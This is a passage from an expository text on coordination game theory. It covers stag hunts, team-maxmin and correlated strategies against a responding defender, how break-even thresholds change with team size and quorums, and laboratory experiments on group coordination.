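Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, begin with two hunters who have lost track of each other, and ask both what a hunter should do and what she will do. The results on global games and long-run habits mostly bear on what players will do. They give reasons to expect that strangers, or a large group with no strong history, will settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. (How well people fit that expectation is a matter for the experiments, which have a section of their own.)

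A player's choice should depend on how likely the particular teammate is to join. Suppose the safe gain is 3, so that p* is 0.6 and joint safety is risk-dominant, and the teammate has joined 18 of the last 20 calls for a strike. If 90% is a fair estimate of the odds, striking averages 4.5 points, compared with 3 for the safe objective, and the player should strike. Now suppose the safe gain is 2, so that the joint strike is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, but the teammate joins only one call in five. Striking then averages 1 point, compared with 2 for the safe objective, and the player should take the safe objective.

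With only a few observations, the raw frequency is a poor estimate, because a teammate who has joined both times is not certain to join again. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this. If every possible joining rate seemed equally likely at first, and the teammate has joined k times out of n, the estimate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). With no observations this gives one half, so the player makes the risk-dominant move. With a safe gain of 3, a single join raises the estimate to two thirds, which is enough to strike. In Aumann's game, six joins in a row bring the estimate exactly to the required 7/8, and a seventh makes the coordinated move the better choice. A player who starts out thinking that strangers are unlikely to join will need more.

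The observations have to come from comparable situations. A teammate who joined ten times when the safe objective was worth 1 point gave up little by joining. Counting only their own points, they needed to be 20% sure that their partner would join too. When the safe objective is worth 3 points, they need to be 60% sure, so a perfect record at 1 point is weaker evidence that they will join at 3 than it looks. The teammate's choice also depends on the player's own record, because the teammate is making the same kind of estimate. A joint strike that both remember raises both estimates.

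Comparing p with p* does not help a pair that has settled into playing safe, because each correctly expects the other to do so again. A player who looks beyond the next move may still strike alone, hoping to change the teammate's mind. The attempt gives up the safe gain of 2 points, and success would bring 3 extra points in every later round. With ten more rounds to play, the attempt is worth making if it has more than about a 7% chance of bringing the teammate along for all ten.

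## The case for planning against an opponent who responds

Comparing p* with the odds that a teammate will join assumes that the target's value is fixed. In a match, the opposing team can lower that value by defending the target when it expects an attack. If a pair strikes whenever the odds look good, a responding opponent will learn to defend the target, and the payoffs used to calculate p* will no longer hold.

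The opposing team can't be modeled as another player in the stag hunt when the two sides want exactly opposite things. In a stag hunt, the joint strike and joint safety are both equilibria, and both players prefer the joint strike. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Suppose there were two equilibria, A and B, and Blue's payoff were higher in A. Red could then switch from its A strategy to its B strategy. Blue would get at most its payoff in B, because its strategy in B is already a best reply to Red's. Red would therefore gain by switching, so A can't have been an equilibrium.

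Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, adds that the equilibria of such a game are interchangeable. If Blue plays its part of one equilibrium and Red plays its part of another, the result is also an equilibrium with the same payoff. In a stag hunt, the same mismatch leaves one hunter hunting the stag alone. Strict opponents therefore avoid the hunters' main problem, which is settling on the same equilibrium.

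The stag hunt fits players who can gain together, most obviously teammates. It can also fit rivals in a contest of three or more sides, if two trailing players can bring down the leader only by attacking at the same time. A later section describes learning programs that form such temporary alliances in the game Agar.io. Even two opposing teams can share an interest for a while, for instance when a draw would send both through to the next round. But an ordinary match between two sides combines a coordination problem inside each team with a zero-sum game between them.

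### Adding a defender to the example

Suppose an opposing defender can either guard the strong target or leave it open, and must choose without seeing what the two teammates will do. If the target is open, the payoffs are as before. If the defender guards it, a strike gains nothing, even with two attackers, but the safe objective pays 3 points instead of 2 because the defender is busy elsewhere. The teammates share one payoff, and the defender loses whatever they gain. The team's totals are:

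| | Target open | Target guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Both strike** | 10 | 0 |
| **One strikes, one plays safe** | 2 | 3 |
| **Both play safe** | 4 | 6 |

Let g be the probability that the defender guards. On average, a joint strike brings 10(1 − g), a lone strike beside a safe teammate brings 2 + g, and joint safety brings 4 + 2g. A player who joins a striking teammate therefore gains 10(1 − g) − (2 + g), and a player who strikes alone loses (4 + 2g) − (2 + g), which is 2 + g. The break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss:

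p*(g) = (2 + g) / (10(1 − g))

| Guarding probability g | Joint strike | Lone strike | Joint safety | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.90 |

With no guard, p* is 0.2, as found earlier for a shared payoff. As g rises, p* increases at a growing rate because guarding makes the strike worth less and the safe objective worth more. At g = 8/11, or about 0.73, p* reaches 1. Above that, a player shouldn't strike even if their teammate is certain to strike.

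A pair that can decide together should stop striking once the defender guards more than half the time, because joint safety then has a higher payoff than a joint strike. If the defender guards between half and 8/11 of the time, a player who knows that the teammate is already committed to the strike should still join, because letting the teammate strike alone would be worse, but both would have done better to play safe.

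So the opponent sets the threshold. Suppose the defender has guarded one time in four so far, and the teammate joins nine times in ten. Striking then averages about 7.0 points and playing safe about 2.5, so the pair should strike every time. But a defender who noticed would start to guard every time, and the strike would then average 0 points.

### Striking one time in six

If the pair always strikes, the team gets 0 because the defender always guards. If it never strikes, the defender never needs to guard and the team gets 4. The pair can do better than either by being unpredictable about when it strikes.

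Suppose both players strike together with probability s and otherwise both play safe. If the defender leaves the target open, the team averages 10s + 4(1 − s) = 4 + 6s. If the defender guards it, the team averages 6(1 − s) = 6 − 6s. Striking more often helps against an open target and hurts against a guarded one, so the worse of the two averages is highest where they are equal. They are equal at s = 1/6, where the team averages 5 whatever the defender does.

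If the defender guards half the time, a joint strike and joint safety are each worth 5 and a mismatch is worth 2.5, so no plan can guarantee more than 5.

A correlated team strategy is a plan in which teammates pick their moves together using a shared random signal hidden from the opponent. For example, a pair could roll a die before the match, once for each chance they expect, memorise the results, and strike on the chances for which they rolled a six. In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (2021), Farina describes the same idea with teammates who write several complete plans, seal each in an envelope, and draw one at random just before play. Teammates don't need to meet if both can observe something like a common clock and use it to generate the same random choice. The opponent may see the clock too, so the rule that turns it into a choice has to stay secret.

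The signal also removes the doubt that makes a stag hunt hard. When the die result means strike, each player knows that the other has the same result, so the probability that the other joins is close to 1. The defender sees only that strikes happen about one time in six.

The plan depends on secrecy. If the defender can read the signal, they guard whenever the pair strikes and leave the target open whenever it doesn't. The team then gets 0 one time in six and 4 the rest of the time, an average of 3.33, which is less than it would get by never striking. The plan is still better than never striking if the defender reads the signal less than 60% of the time.

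A bigger prize helps the pair by keeping the defender at the target while the pair collects more from the safe objective. It doesn't make the pair strike more often. If a joint strike on an open target were worth 20 points instead of 10, the best plan would be to strike only one time in eleven. The defender would guard about 73% of the time, up from 50%, so a joint strike would be worth no more than playing safe. The team's guarantee would rise from 5 to about 5.45.

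### Teammates who randomise separately

Without a shared signal, the teammates can agree beforehand how often each will strike, but each must randomize independently. If each strikes one time in six, they make different moves 28% of the time. Against an open target the team then averages 3.61, less than the 4 it would get by never striking.

No other pair of probabilities makes striking worthwhile. If the teammates strike with probabilities x and y, the team averages 4 − 2(x + y) + 10xy against an open target and 6 − 3(x + y) against a guarded one. The team averages more than 4 against a guarded target only if x + y is below 2/3, and against an open one only if 5xy is larger than x + y. For a given sum, xy is largest when x and y are equal, so the second condition requires x + y to be above 4/5. The two conditions can't both hold, so the best the pair can guarantee is 4, by never striking.

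This guarantee is the team-maxmin value, the most a team can guarantee against a responding opponent when each teammate randomises separately. The idea comes from *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), by von Stengel and Koller, which considers a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single adversary. The members can talk before play but not during it. As Iimura reports their results, a finite game always has a best set of separate strategies for the team, and the adversary always has a strategy that forms an equilibrium with it. These team-maxmin equilibria are exactly the ones that give the team the highest payoff. Iimura extended the existence result to games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as how much effort to make, provided the payoffs meet certain conditions.

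In the example's team-maxmin equilibrium, both teammates play safe and the defender leaves the target open. A joint strike would bring 10 points, but a teammate who strikes alone lowers the total from 4 to 2, and an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the pair could switch together, the defender's strategy would be poor. Von Stengel and Koller stressed this weakness in the adversary's position.

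The game has two other equilibria. In one, the defender leaves the target open, each teammate strikes 20% of the time, and the team averages 3.6. In the other, each teammate strikes about 36% of the time, the defender guards about 35% of the time, and the team averages 3.85. Both averages are less than 4, as the theorem requires. In other games the shortfall can be much larger. Suppose a joint strike is worth 1 point, every other combination is worth nothing, and no defender can interfere. Both teammates playing safe is then an equilibrium worth nothing, because neither can gain by changing moves alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, proved that the team's average in the worst equilibrium can be lower than in the team-maxmin equilibrium by any factor, even with two teammates who have two moves each.

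It also matters who must commit first. If the defender must fix a guarding probability and the pair knows it, the pair can choose the better joint move, so the defender can't hold the team below 5. If the pair must fix its separate probabilities and the defender knows them, the pair can guarantee only 4. In a two-player zero-sum game these two numbers are always equal, as John von Neumann proved in 1928. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, studied how large the difference can be for teams. A shared signal hidden from the defender removes the difference, because it lets the team act as one player.

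### What a shared signal is worth

Farina uses a simpler game to show how much a signal can matter. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 point from the opponent if all three pennies match, and otherwise nobody scores.

If the teammates share a coin flip hidden from the opponent, they can both show heads half the time and both show tails half the time. Whatever the opponent does, it matches them half the time, so the team averages 1/2. If each teammate flips separately, both show heads a quarter of the time and both show tails a quarter of the time, so the team averages 1/4.

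The teammates can't improve on 1/4 by changing the odds. If they show heads with probabilities x and y, the opponent can hold them to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these two numbers is x(1 − x) times y(1 − y). Each of those factors is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller of the two numbers is at most 1/4.

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between the two guarantees the price of uncorrelation. It is 2 in the penny game and 5/4 in the example with the defender. They measure payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 because a ratio makes little sense when payoffs can be negative. They proved that the price is never more than m^(n − 2), where m is the number of moves each player has and n is the number of players, including the opponent. With two teammates and two moves each, the limit is 2, which the penny game reaches. The limit is 4 with three teammates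 and two moves each, and 5 with two teammates and five moves each.

The proof turns a shared plan into separate ones. One teammate plays each move as often as in the shared plan, and every other teammate picks at random, with equal odds, among the moves the plan ever gives them. The team then makes each joint move in the plan at least 1/m^(n − 2) times as often as before. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that fraction of its guarantee.

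In the defender example, one teammate would strike one-sixth of the time and the other would strike half the time. The pair would then be sure of 3.5 points, well above the promised 2.5 but below the 4 they get by never striking. The recipe is therefore useful for guaranteeing a score, but not for deciding how to play.

Schulman and Vazirani measure the loss as a difference, which they call the defensive gap. In one of their games, two teams have the same number of players, and each player chooses between two moves. A team whose members all make the same move beats a team whose members don't. If both teams are unanimous, one team wins when the teams' moves match and the other wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, the game is a draw. The game is even between teams with hidden signals. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a pair whose members randomise separately loses an average of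 0.5 points a round against an opponent who responds, and a team of five loses 0.94.

These are worst cases. In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2018) found that teams lost very little by not communicating in randomly generated games. The loss is probably larger for a team whose best move works only if everyone makes it.

Celli and Gatti also show that communicating during play can be worth even more than agreeing on a plan beforehand. In one of their games, the opponent chooses a move, one teammate, called the spy, sees it, and the remaining teammates must all choose the same move as the opponent to win 1 point. With two other teammates and two moves each, the team can guarantee 1/4 if nobody communicates, 1/2 if the teammates can only agree on a hidden signal beforehand, and 1 if the spy can report during play.

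The defender example is similar. If one teammate could see whether the target was guarded and tell the other in time, the pair would strike exactly when it was open. The defender would then do best to guard every time, and the team would get 6. So the pair can guarantee 4 by randomising separately, 5 with a hidden signal, and 6 with a scout and a private channel.

Some teams can't communicate. Celli and Gatti mention security agencies that protect the same site but can't share information for organisational reasons, and units that must operate in silence.

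### Working out the plan

For a single choice like the one in the example, a correlated plan is easy to find. A computer treats the team as one player whose moves are the team's joint moves, then solves the resulting two-player game by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The number of joint moves grows quickly with team size, so ten teammates with two moves each have 1,024.

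Finding the best separate strategies is much harder, because the team's payoff depends on the product of the players' probabilities. Basilico and colleagues calculated that, for two teammates with ten moves each, one known method would need more than 2^87 steps to get within a tenth of the payoff range. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) shows that approximating some equilibrium is probably easier than finding the best one. But that equilibrium may be a poor one for the team, like the one that pays 3.85.

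In a game with several moves, correlated plans become hard to compute too, because teammates see different things as play goes on. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to a team using coded calls. One player privately learns which of two options is right and may call out one of them, but the opponent also hears the call. The teammate and the opponent then each guess. The team wins 1 point if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 point otherwise.

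Without a shared secret, an honest call helps the opponent as much as the teammate, and the team does no better than if both guess blindly, winning a quarter of the time for an average payoff of −1/2. If the teammates secretly flip a coin before play, they can use the result to disguise the call. On heads, the caller tells the truth. On tails, the caller names the wrong option and the teammate does the opposite of what they hear. The teammate is always right, the opponent learns nothing from the call, and the average payoff rises to 0.

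Their method finds such plans by replacing the team with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every teammate knows. The coordinator gives each teammate an instruction for every private situation they might be in. This turns the problem into an ordinary two-player game that existing programs can solve, but the new game can be enormous. In a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, with eight cards and three players, two of them on a team, the original game has 8,401 positions and the coordinator's game has about 618 million. Carminati and colleagues merge situations that differ only in how play reached them, which reduces the team's part to about 1.8 million points joined by 15.6 million links.

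The computation required still grows very quickly as teammates' private information differs more. Finding the best correlated plan against a single opponent is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and the problem is probably harder when both sides are teams. A human team can avoid most of this computation by choosing in advance among a few set plays and ignoring what each player sees during play.

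### Teammates who want different things

All of this assumes that the teammates share one payoff. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, shows what can happen when a planner wrongly assumes this. In the example, the opponent has only one sensible move, and the two teammates play a game of chicken. If both give way, each gets 6. If one dares and the other gives way, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, neither gets anything.

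A planner who credits each teammate with the average of their payoffs will tell both to give way, for a total of 12. Each player can then get 7 instead of 6 by daring, but if both dare, the team gets 0.

Zhang's alternative, the co-opetition equilibrium, is a correlated plan in which the opponent makes a best reply and no teammate gains by disobeying the instruction they receive. In the best such plan, both teammates are told to give way half the time. The other half of the time, one is told to dare and the other to give way, and each is told to dare equally often. A teammate told to give way knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same. Giving way then averages 4 × (2/3 + 1/2) = 14/3 points, and so does daring. The plan earns the team 10.5 points, compared with 9.33 at the best equilibrium without a shared signal.

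In general these plans are hard to compute, and ignoring the differences between teammates' payoffs can cause an arbitrarily large loss. But Zhang identifies a large class of games where the differences do no harm. If every teammate gets a fixed positive share of the team's total, the team can plan as a single player, even if the shares are unequal. For example, two players who split the prize money 60 to 40 prefer the same strikes.

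Players who count only their own points don't fit this description. In the defender example, such a player's break-even probability is (2 + g) / (5(1 − g)), twice that of a player who counts the team's total. When the defender guards half the time, this probability is exactly 1, so the player would only break even by following a signal to strike, even if certain that the teammate would too. A player who counts the total needs to be only 50% sure. The one-in-six plan therefore works in theory for two self-interested players, but it fails if either has any doubt that the other will follow the signal.

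### Whose worst case to assume

Maximin, the rule of planning for the worst case, seems useless in a plain stag hunt, because a player who applies it alone always plays safe, even if the joint strike is worth 500 points and the teammate has joined every time for ten years.

The trouble lies in treating the teammate as an enemy. Assuming the worst makes sense against a responding opponent, because the opponent gains by bringing it about. A teammate who lets a partner strike alone in the running example gets 2 points instead of 5, or brings the team's total down from 10 to 2 if they share a payoff. They may still do it, out of doubt or by mistake, but the sensible way to allow for that is to estimate how likely it is and compare the estimate with p*. (A saboteur, who only pretends to be a teammate, is an opponent in this respect, and the section on talk deals with that case.)

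The team should therefore choose its joint plan by assuming the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Under this rule, if no defender can reach the target, the team makes the joint strike, which guarantees 10. With a defender and a hidden signal, it strikes one time in six.

With a defender and no signal, planning against the opponent recommends never striking, which is also what a player who distrusted their teammate would do. But if a joint strike on an open target is worth more than 12 points to the team, teammates who randomise separately should sometimes strike. At 20 points, each should strike about 27% of the time, which guarantees the team an average of 4.38 points.

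### What caution costs

The one-in-six plan averages 5 against every defender, including a bad one. A pair that knew how often the defender guarded could do better:

| Guarding probability | Best joint move | Its average | Given up by the one-in-six plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strike | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | Strike | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Either | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Play safe | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Play safe | 6 | 1 |

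Caution loses the most against a defender who neglects the target, giving up half the possible points. Some obstacles don't respond at all, such as a computer-controlled guard that patrols on a fixed schedule. Against such a guard, the pair only needs to estimate g and should make the better joint move every time.

If a pair with a hidden signal strikes one time in three, it averages 6 when the target is always open and 4 when the defender always guards. Even the lower figure is no worse than the guarantee from never striking. A pair that thinks the defender guards less than half the time can therefore strike more often than one time in six and still limit its losses if it is wrong.

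A careless defender is hard to tell from a good one. If a pair has never struck and has always found the target open, the defender may be careless or may have noticed that there is nothing to guard against. The pair can find out only by striking, because a good defender will start to guard in response and a careless one won't.

A surprise strike gains points against both. Suppose a pair that has always played safe has ten chances left. If the target is open, striking at once and then switching to the one-in-six plan averages 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 points, compared with 50 from following the plan throughout. If the defender is guarding, the average is 45. The surprise is therefore worth trying if the target is more likely to be open than not. A defender who expects it can guard on that chance with probability one half, which brings the average back to 50.

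## How the answer changes with the size of the team

The team has had two members so far. When a coordinated move needs more people, a player who joins depends on several teammates at once. Several theories select the less risky equilibrium. They all select the same one for two players, but their selections start to differ at three.

Van Damme and Carlsson set up the game for n teammates. The safe move pays x whatever the others do, and the coordinated move pays more as more players make it. Full success pays 1, so x is the safe payoff as a fraction of the prize. In the strictest version, the coordinated move pays nothing unless everyone joins. Everyone joining and everyone playing safe are both equilibria at any team size. A player breaks even by joining when the probability that all the others join is x. The break-even probability was also x for two players when a lone attempt paid nothing,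 but there it was the probability that one teammate joins.

Suppose each of four teammates gets 10 points if all four coordinate, 3 for playing safe, and 0 for a failed attempt to coordinate, so x = 0.3. Under each theory, players should make the coordinated move if x is below a certain cut-off and play safe if it is above. The section on talk describes experiments in which language models played this game.

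### Four cut-offs

The economist Werner Güth proposed in 1990 that each player should picture all the others making the same choice. That turns the game into a stag hunt against a single partner, so the cut-off is 1/2 for a team of any size. Güth admitted that ignoring the number of players might be a serious defect.

Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance starts from the first beliefs described earlier, in which each player expects a teammate to join with probability 1 − x. They treat the teammates' choices as independent, so the chance that all the others join is (1 − x)^(n − 1). The cut-off is the value of x that equals this chance, which for four players is about 0.318. (This leaves out the priority they gave to payoff dominance.)

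In a global game, each player sees x with a small private error and again joins when their reading is below some boundary. A player whose reading is exactly at the boundary is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the n readings. The number of teammates who join is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1, so the chance that all of them join is 1/n. Van Damme and Carlsson proved this for the case where every value of x is equally likely beforehand.

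Güth and Kalkofen suggested in 1989 that players should choose the equilibrium that holds up under more doubt about what the others will do. If teammates choose independently, a player should join when joining would be better than the safe move even if each teammate decided by tossing a fair coin. The cut-off is therefore (1/2)^(n − 1), the chance that all n − 1 teammates join.

| Team size, all must join | Güth | Harsanyi and Selten | Global games | Güth and Kalkofen |
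|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

With x = 0.3, the four teammates should make the coordinated move according to Güth and according to Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, but they should play safe according to global games and according to Güth and Kalkofen.

### Whether teammates move together

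Van Damme and Carlsson trace the disagreement to what each theory assumes about how closely the other players' choices are linked. In the four-player game the assumptions are:

| Theory | Assumption about the three teammates | Chance that all three join | Average payoff from joining (safe move pays 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | All three do the same thing, and either choice is equally likely | 0.5 | 5 |
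| Harsanyi and Selten | Each joins independently with probability 0.7 | 0.343 | 3.43 |
| Global games | 0, 1, 2 or 3 join, all equally likely | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | Each joins independently with probability 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

Under every assumption except Harsanyi and Selten's, each teammate has a probability of 1/2 of joining. These assumptions differ in the correlation between two teammates' choices, which is 1 for Güth, 1/3 for global games and 0 for Güth and Kalkofen. In a pair, each player has only one teammate, so this correlation doesn't arise and the theories agree.

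A player who knows their teammates can replace these assumptions with an estimate. If the three teammates decide independently and each joins with probability q, joining is worthwhile when q³ is at least 0.3, so q must be at least about 0.67. If the three always act as a block, a 30% chance that they join is enough. Real teams probably fall in between, because teammates hear the same call and see the same target, but each also has private reasons to hold back. Match records can provide the estimate if the player counts how often all three joined, not how often each one did. Three teammates who each join 60% of the time might all join on 60% of occasions if they act as a block, or on only 22% if they decide independently.

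Sharing the payoff helps more as the team grows. If every member of the four-player team counts the team's total, a player whose teammates all join gains 37 points by joining too, because the total is 40 instead of 3. Joining a failed attempt still loses 3 points. The required probability that all three teammates join is therefore 3/40, or 0.075, a quarter of what it is without sharing. All four theories then favor the coordinated move. If the teammates decide independently, each needs to join only about 42% of the time. In general, a player who shares fully needs a probability of x/n, which is always less than 1/n, so under global games such players should join whenever the prize is worth more than the safe move.

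### Unanimity and quorums

Suppose the same target falls if any three of the four players attack it. At the global-games boundary, the number of other attackers is still equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but 2 or 3 is now enough. The cut-off doubles to 0.5, and since x is 0.3, the players should join. If teammates decide independently, the probability with which each must join falls from 0.67 to about 0.36.

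| How many of the four must join | Güth | Harsanyi and Selten | Global games | Güth and Kalkofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.682 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

All the theories agree when three of the four players must join, because each player then needs two of the three others, which has an even chance under a fair coin, a flat spread or an all-or-nothing guess. When only two must join, the theories rank in the opposite order from when all four must, because independent choices make a unanimous "no" as unlikely as a unanimous "yes".

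If K of n members must join, the global-games cut-off is 1 − (K − 1)/n. Adding members lowers it when everyone must join and raises it when K stays fixed. When x = 0.3 and three teammates who decide independently must all join, each needs to be about 55% likely to join for joining to be worthwhile. In a team of ten, that rises to 87% if everyone must join and falls to about 12% if any three are enough.

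A move that needs every member is harder to sustain in a larger team, even when all are willing to cooperate. In Van Damme and Carlsson's model, each hunter independently has a chance e of meeting a hare. A group of n hunters can sustain the joint hunt only if (1 − e)^(n − 1) is at least x, where x is the safe payoff as a fraction of the payoff from a successful joint hunt. If x is 0.6 and e is 5%, the largest team that can sustain the joint hunt has ten members.

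Adding a spare attacker can therefore help more than making one attacker more reliable. If a target needs four attackers and each teammate joins 60% of the time, the chance that a player's three teammates all join is 22%, which is too low to justify attacking at x = 0.3. If a fifth member may also attack, and each attacker still gets 10 points, the player needs only three of four teammates to join, and the chance of that is 48%.

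De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, analyse players who don't know how many others there are. In their example, people decide whether to subscribe to an online platform. Staying out is worth 0.6, and subscribing is worth 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise. One person in seven subscribes regardless, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. If everyone knows the expected number of people and it is between about 1.1 and 6.4, there is one equilibrium where the undecided all subscribe and another where they all stay out. If each person instead sees the expected number with a slight private error, the only equilibrium is for the undecided to subscribe when the expected number is above 2 and stay out when it is below.

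A larger expected group therefore makes players more willing to subscribe, because it probably contains more people who will subscribe regardless of what others do. If two other subscribers are needed instead of one, the boundary rises to about 4.4. Raising the share of enthusiasts to two in seven lowers it to about 1.7.

Calling in more people helps a team if the target needs a fixed number of attackers, but hurts if the plan collapses when one person drops out. De Sinopoli and colleagues illustrate the second case with suspects who can confess to a crime or deny it. Denial works only if nobody confesses, so the more suspects the prosecutor is expected to question, the stronger the case for confessing.

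### What larger groups do

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known evidence on group size. Groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each time, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents per unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents per unit of their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

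If players consider only efforts 7 and 1, this is a stag hunt in which choosing 7 breaks even when there is a 50% chance that everyone else chooses it. In a pair, neither effort is therefore risk dominant. In a group of 15, a player needs all 14 others to choose 7, so if they decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to do so for 7 to break even.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first choices in the large groups varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest effort. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 96% were choosing 7, the highest, by the fifth round, so the students understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

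The same students then played in pairs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% were choosing 7 within seven rounds. In pairs that changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. To settle on 7, students therefore needed both a small group and a lasting partner whose choices they could influence. Fixed pairs recovered even though their members had just seen effort collapse in a large group.

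According to Crawford, one low effort in a large group makes high effort a losing choice for everyone, and each student who then lowers their effort makes the collapse more certain. In his simplified version, where players change partners, high effort remains the better choice until half the population has switched to low effort. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which the payoff depended on the group's median effort, which one person can hardly change. Groups of nine mostly stayed at the median they started with. The collapse therefore came from the rule that the lowest effort counts, and large groups made it worse.

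Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, separated group size from the number of people who must join. Participants in groups of 4, 7 or 10 chose between a safe payment (€1.50 to €15, in ten steps) and €15 that they received only if at least a third, two thirds or all of the others in their group also took the risk. Nobody learned any results until the end, so participants made their choices without experience of how others played.

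When the necessary share stayed the same, group size had no significant effect on how often people took the risk. In Frankfurt, when all four players had to join, participants on average turned down the lowest 3.25 of the ten safe payments to take the risk. With ten players, the average was 2.67. Under the theory of global games, a risk-neutral player (one who cares only about the average payoff) would turn down two payments in the group of four and at most one in the group of ten.

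Participants lost money because they were nearly as willing to take the risk in large groups as in small ones. When the safe payment was only €1.50, four randomly chosen Frankfurt participants would all have taken the risk 37% of the time, and ten would have done so 2% of the time. About 70% of the participants whose whole group had to join overestimated their chances of success. When only a third of the others had to join, 46% underestimated their chances and 23% overestimated them.

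One of their games is the 10/3/0 game with every payoff multiplied by 1.5. Four Frankfurt participants would all have joined 14% of the time, so about 61% of individuals joined. That is below the necessary 67%, so a risk-neutral player there should have played safe. Heinemann and colleagues also used data from a meeting in Cologne, where most participants were members of the high-IQ society Mensa and played for smaller stakes in the same proportions. About 71% of them joined, enough to make joining the better choice. When only three of the four had to join, the group would have succeeded 88% of the time in Frankfurt and 94% in Cologne.

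Following the global-games cut-off would have given 78% of the Frankfurt participants and 88% of those in Cologne a better expected result than their actual choices did, allowing for their dislike of risk. It would also have done better than Harsanyi and Selten's cut-off for every participant in Frankfurt and 74% of those in Cologne.

Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, tested a different measure of how fragile a joint plan is, proposed by the game theorist Ehud Kalai. It is the number of committed members needed to make joining the best choice for each remaining member, whatever the others do. Participants in groups of 10 or 20 could either join or take a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of €8. Each joiner received €8 if the number of joiners exceeded a threshold, which equals Kalai's measure in this game.

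| Threshold as a share of the group | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, groups of 10 | 97% | 93% | 70% | 37% |
| Joined, groups of 20 | 95% | 90% | 72% | 43% |

Participation fell as the threshold rose, as Kalai's measure implies. But the same threshold of 8 drew 90% of the players in groups of 20 and only 37% in groups of 10. Participation depended on the threshold as a share of the group. The global-games cut-off also depends only on that share, but with these payoffs it predicts that everyone plays safe when the threshold is 60% of the group. About 70% joined at that threshold, and joining was the right choice given how many others joined. When the threshold was 80% of the group, the joiners' chance of success was well under 1%. The experimenters had preselected the "participate" button, which may have raised all of these participation rates.

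*A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) also reports people joining more often than most of the cut-offs imply. Four players each had to pay a cost equal to 0.4 of the prize, and the prize came only if all four paid. Only Güth's cut-off of 0.5 favors joining at that cost, yet about 75% joined. The chance that three such teammates all join is 42%, so joining was just worthwhile. The players met new partners in each of many rounds and could learn what to expect. Bolle also cites an experiment by Feltovich and Grossman in which only about a third of players joined without communication, whether the group had two members or seven. Together, the studies suggest that people hardly adjust to group size alone, even where the need for unanimity makes it important.

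### An experiment to separate the theories

A useful experiment would compare four-player games in which everyone must join with those in which two are enough, and vary x in small steps. A player following global games would switch to the safe move at x = 0.25 when everyone must join and at x = 0.75 when two are enough. The switching points are 0.318 and 0.682 for Harsanyi and Selten, and 0.125 and 0.875 for Güth and Kalkofen. Games in which three of four must join would not distinguish these theories, because all the cut-offs are 0.5 there.

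Under each theory, each pair of switching points adds up to 1. If participants' points add up to much more than 1, they are more optimistic than any of the theories allow, and comparing only the unanimous games could make that optimism look like support for Güth. The safe option should be a lottery ticket for the same prize, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so that dislike of risk can't shift the switching points.

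The experiment would also need many participants, because behaviour changes gradually. In the unanimous four-player game in Frankfurt, the share who took the risk fell from about 78% to about 45% as the safe payment rose from 0.1 to 0.4 of the prize, with no sharp drop.

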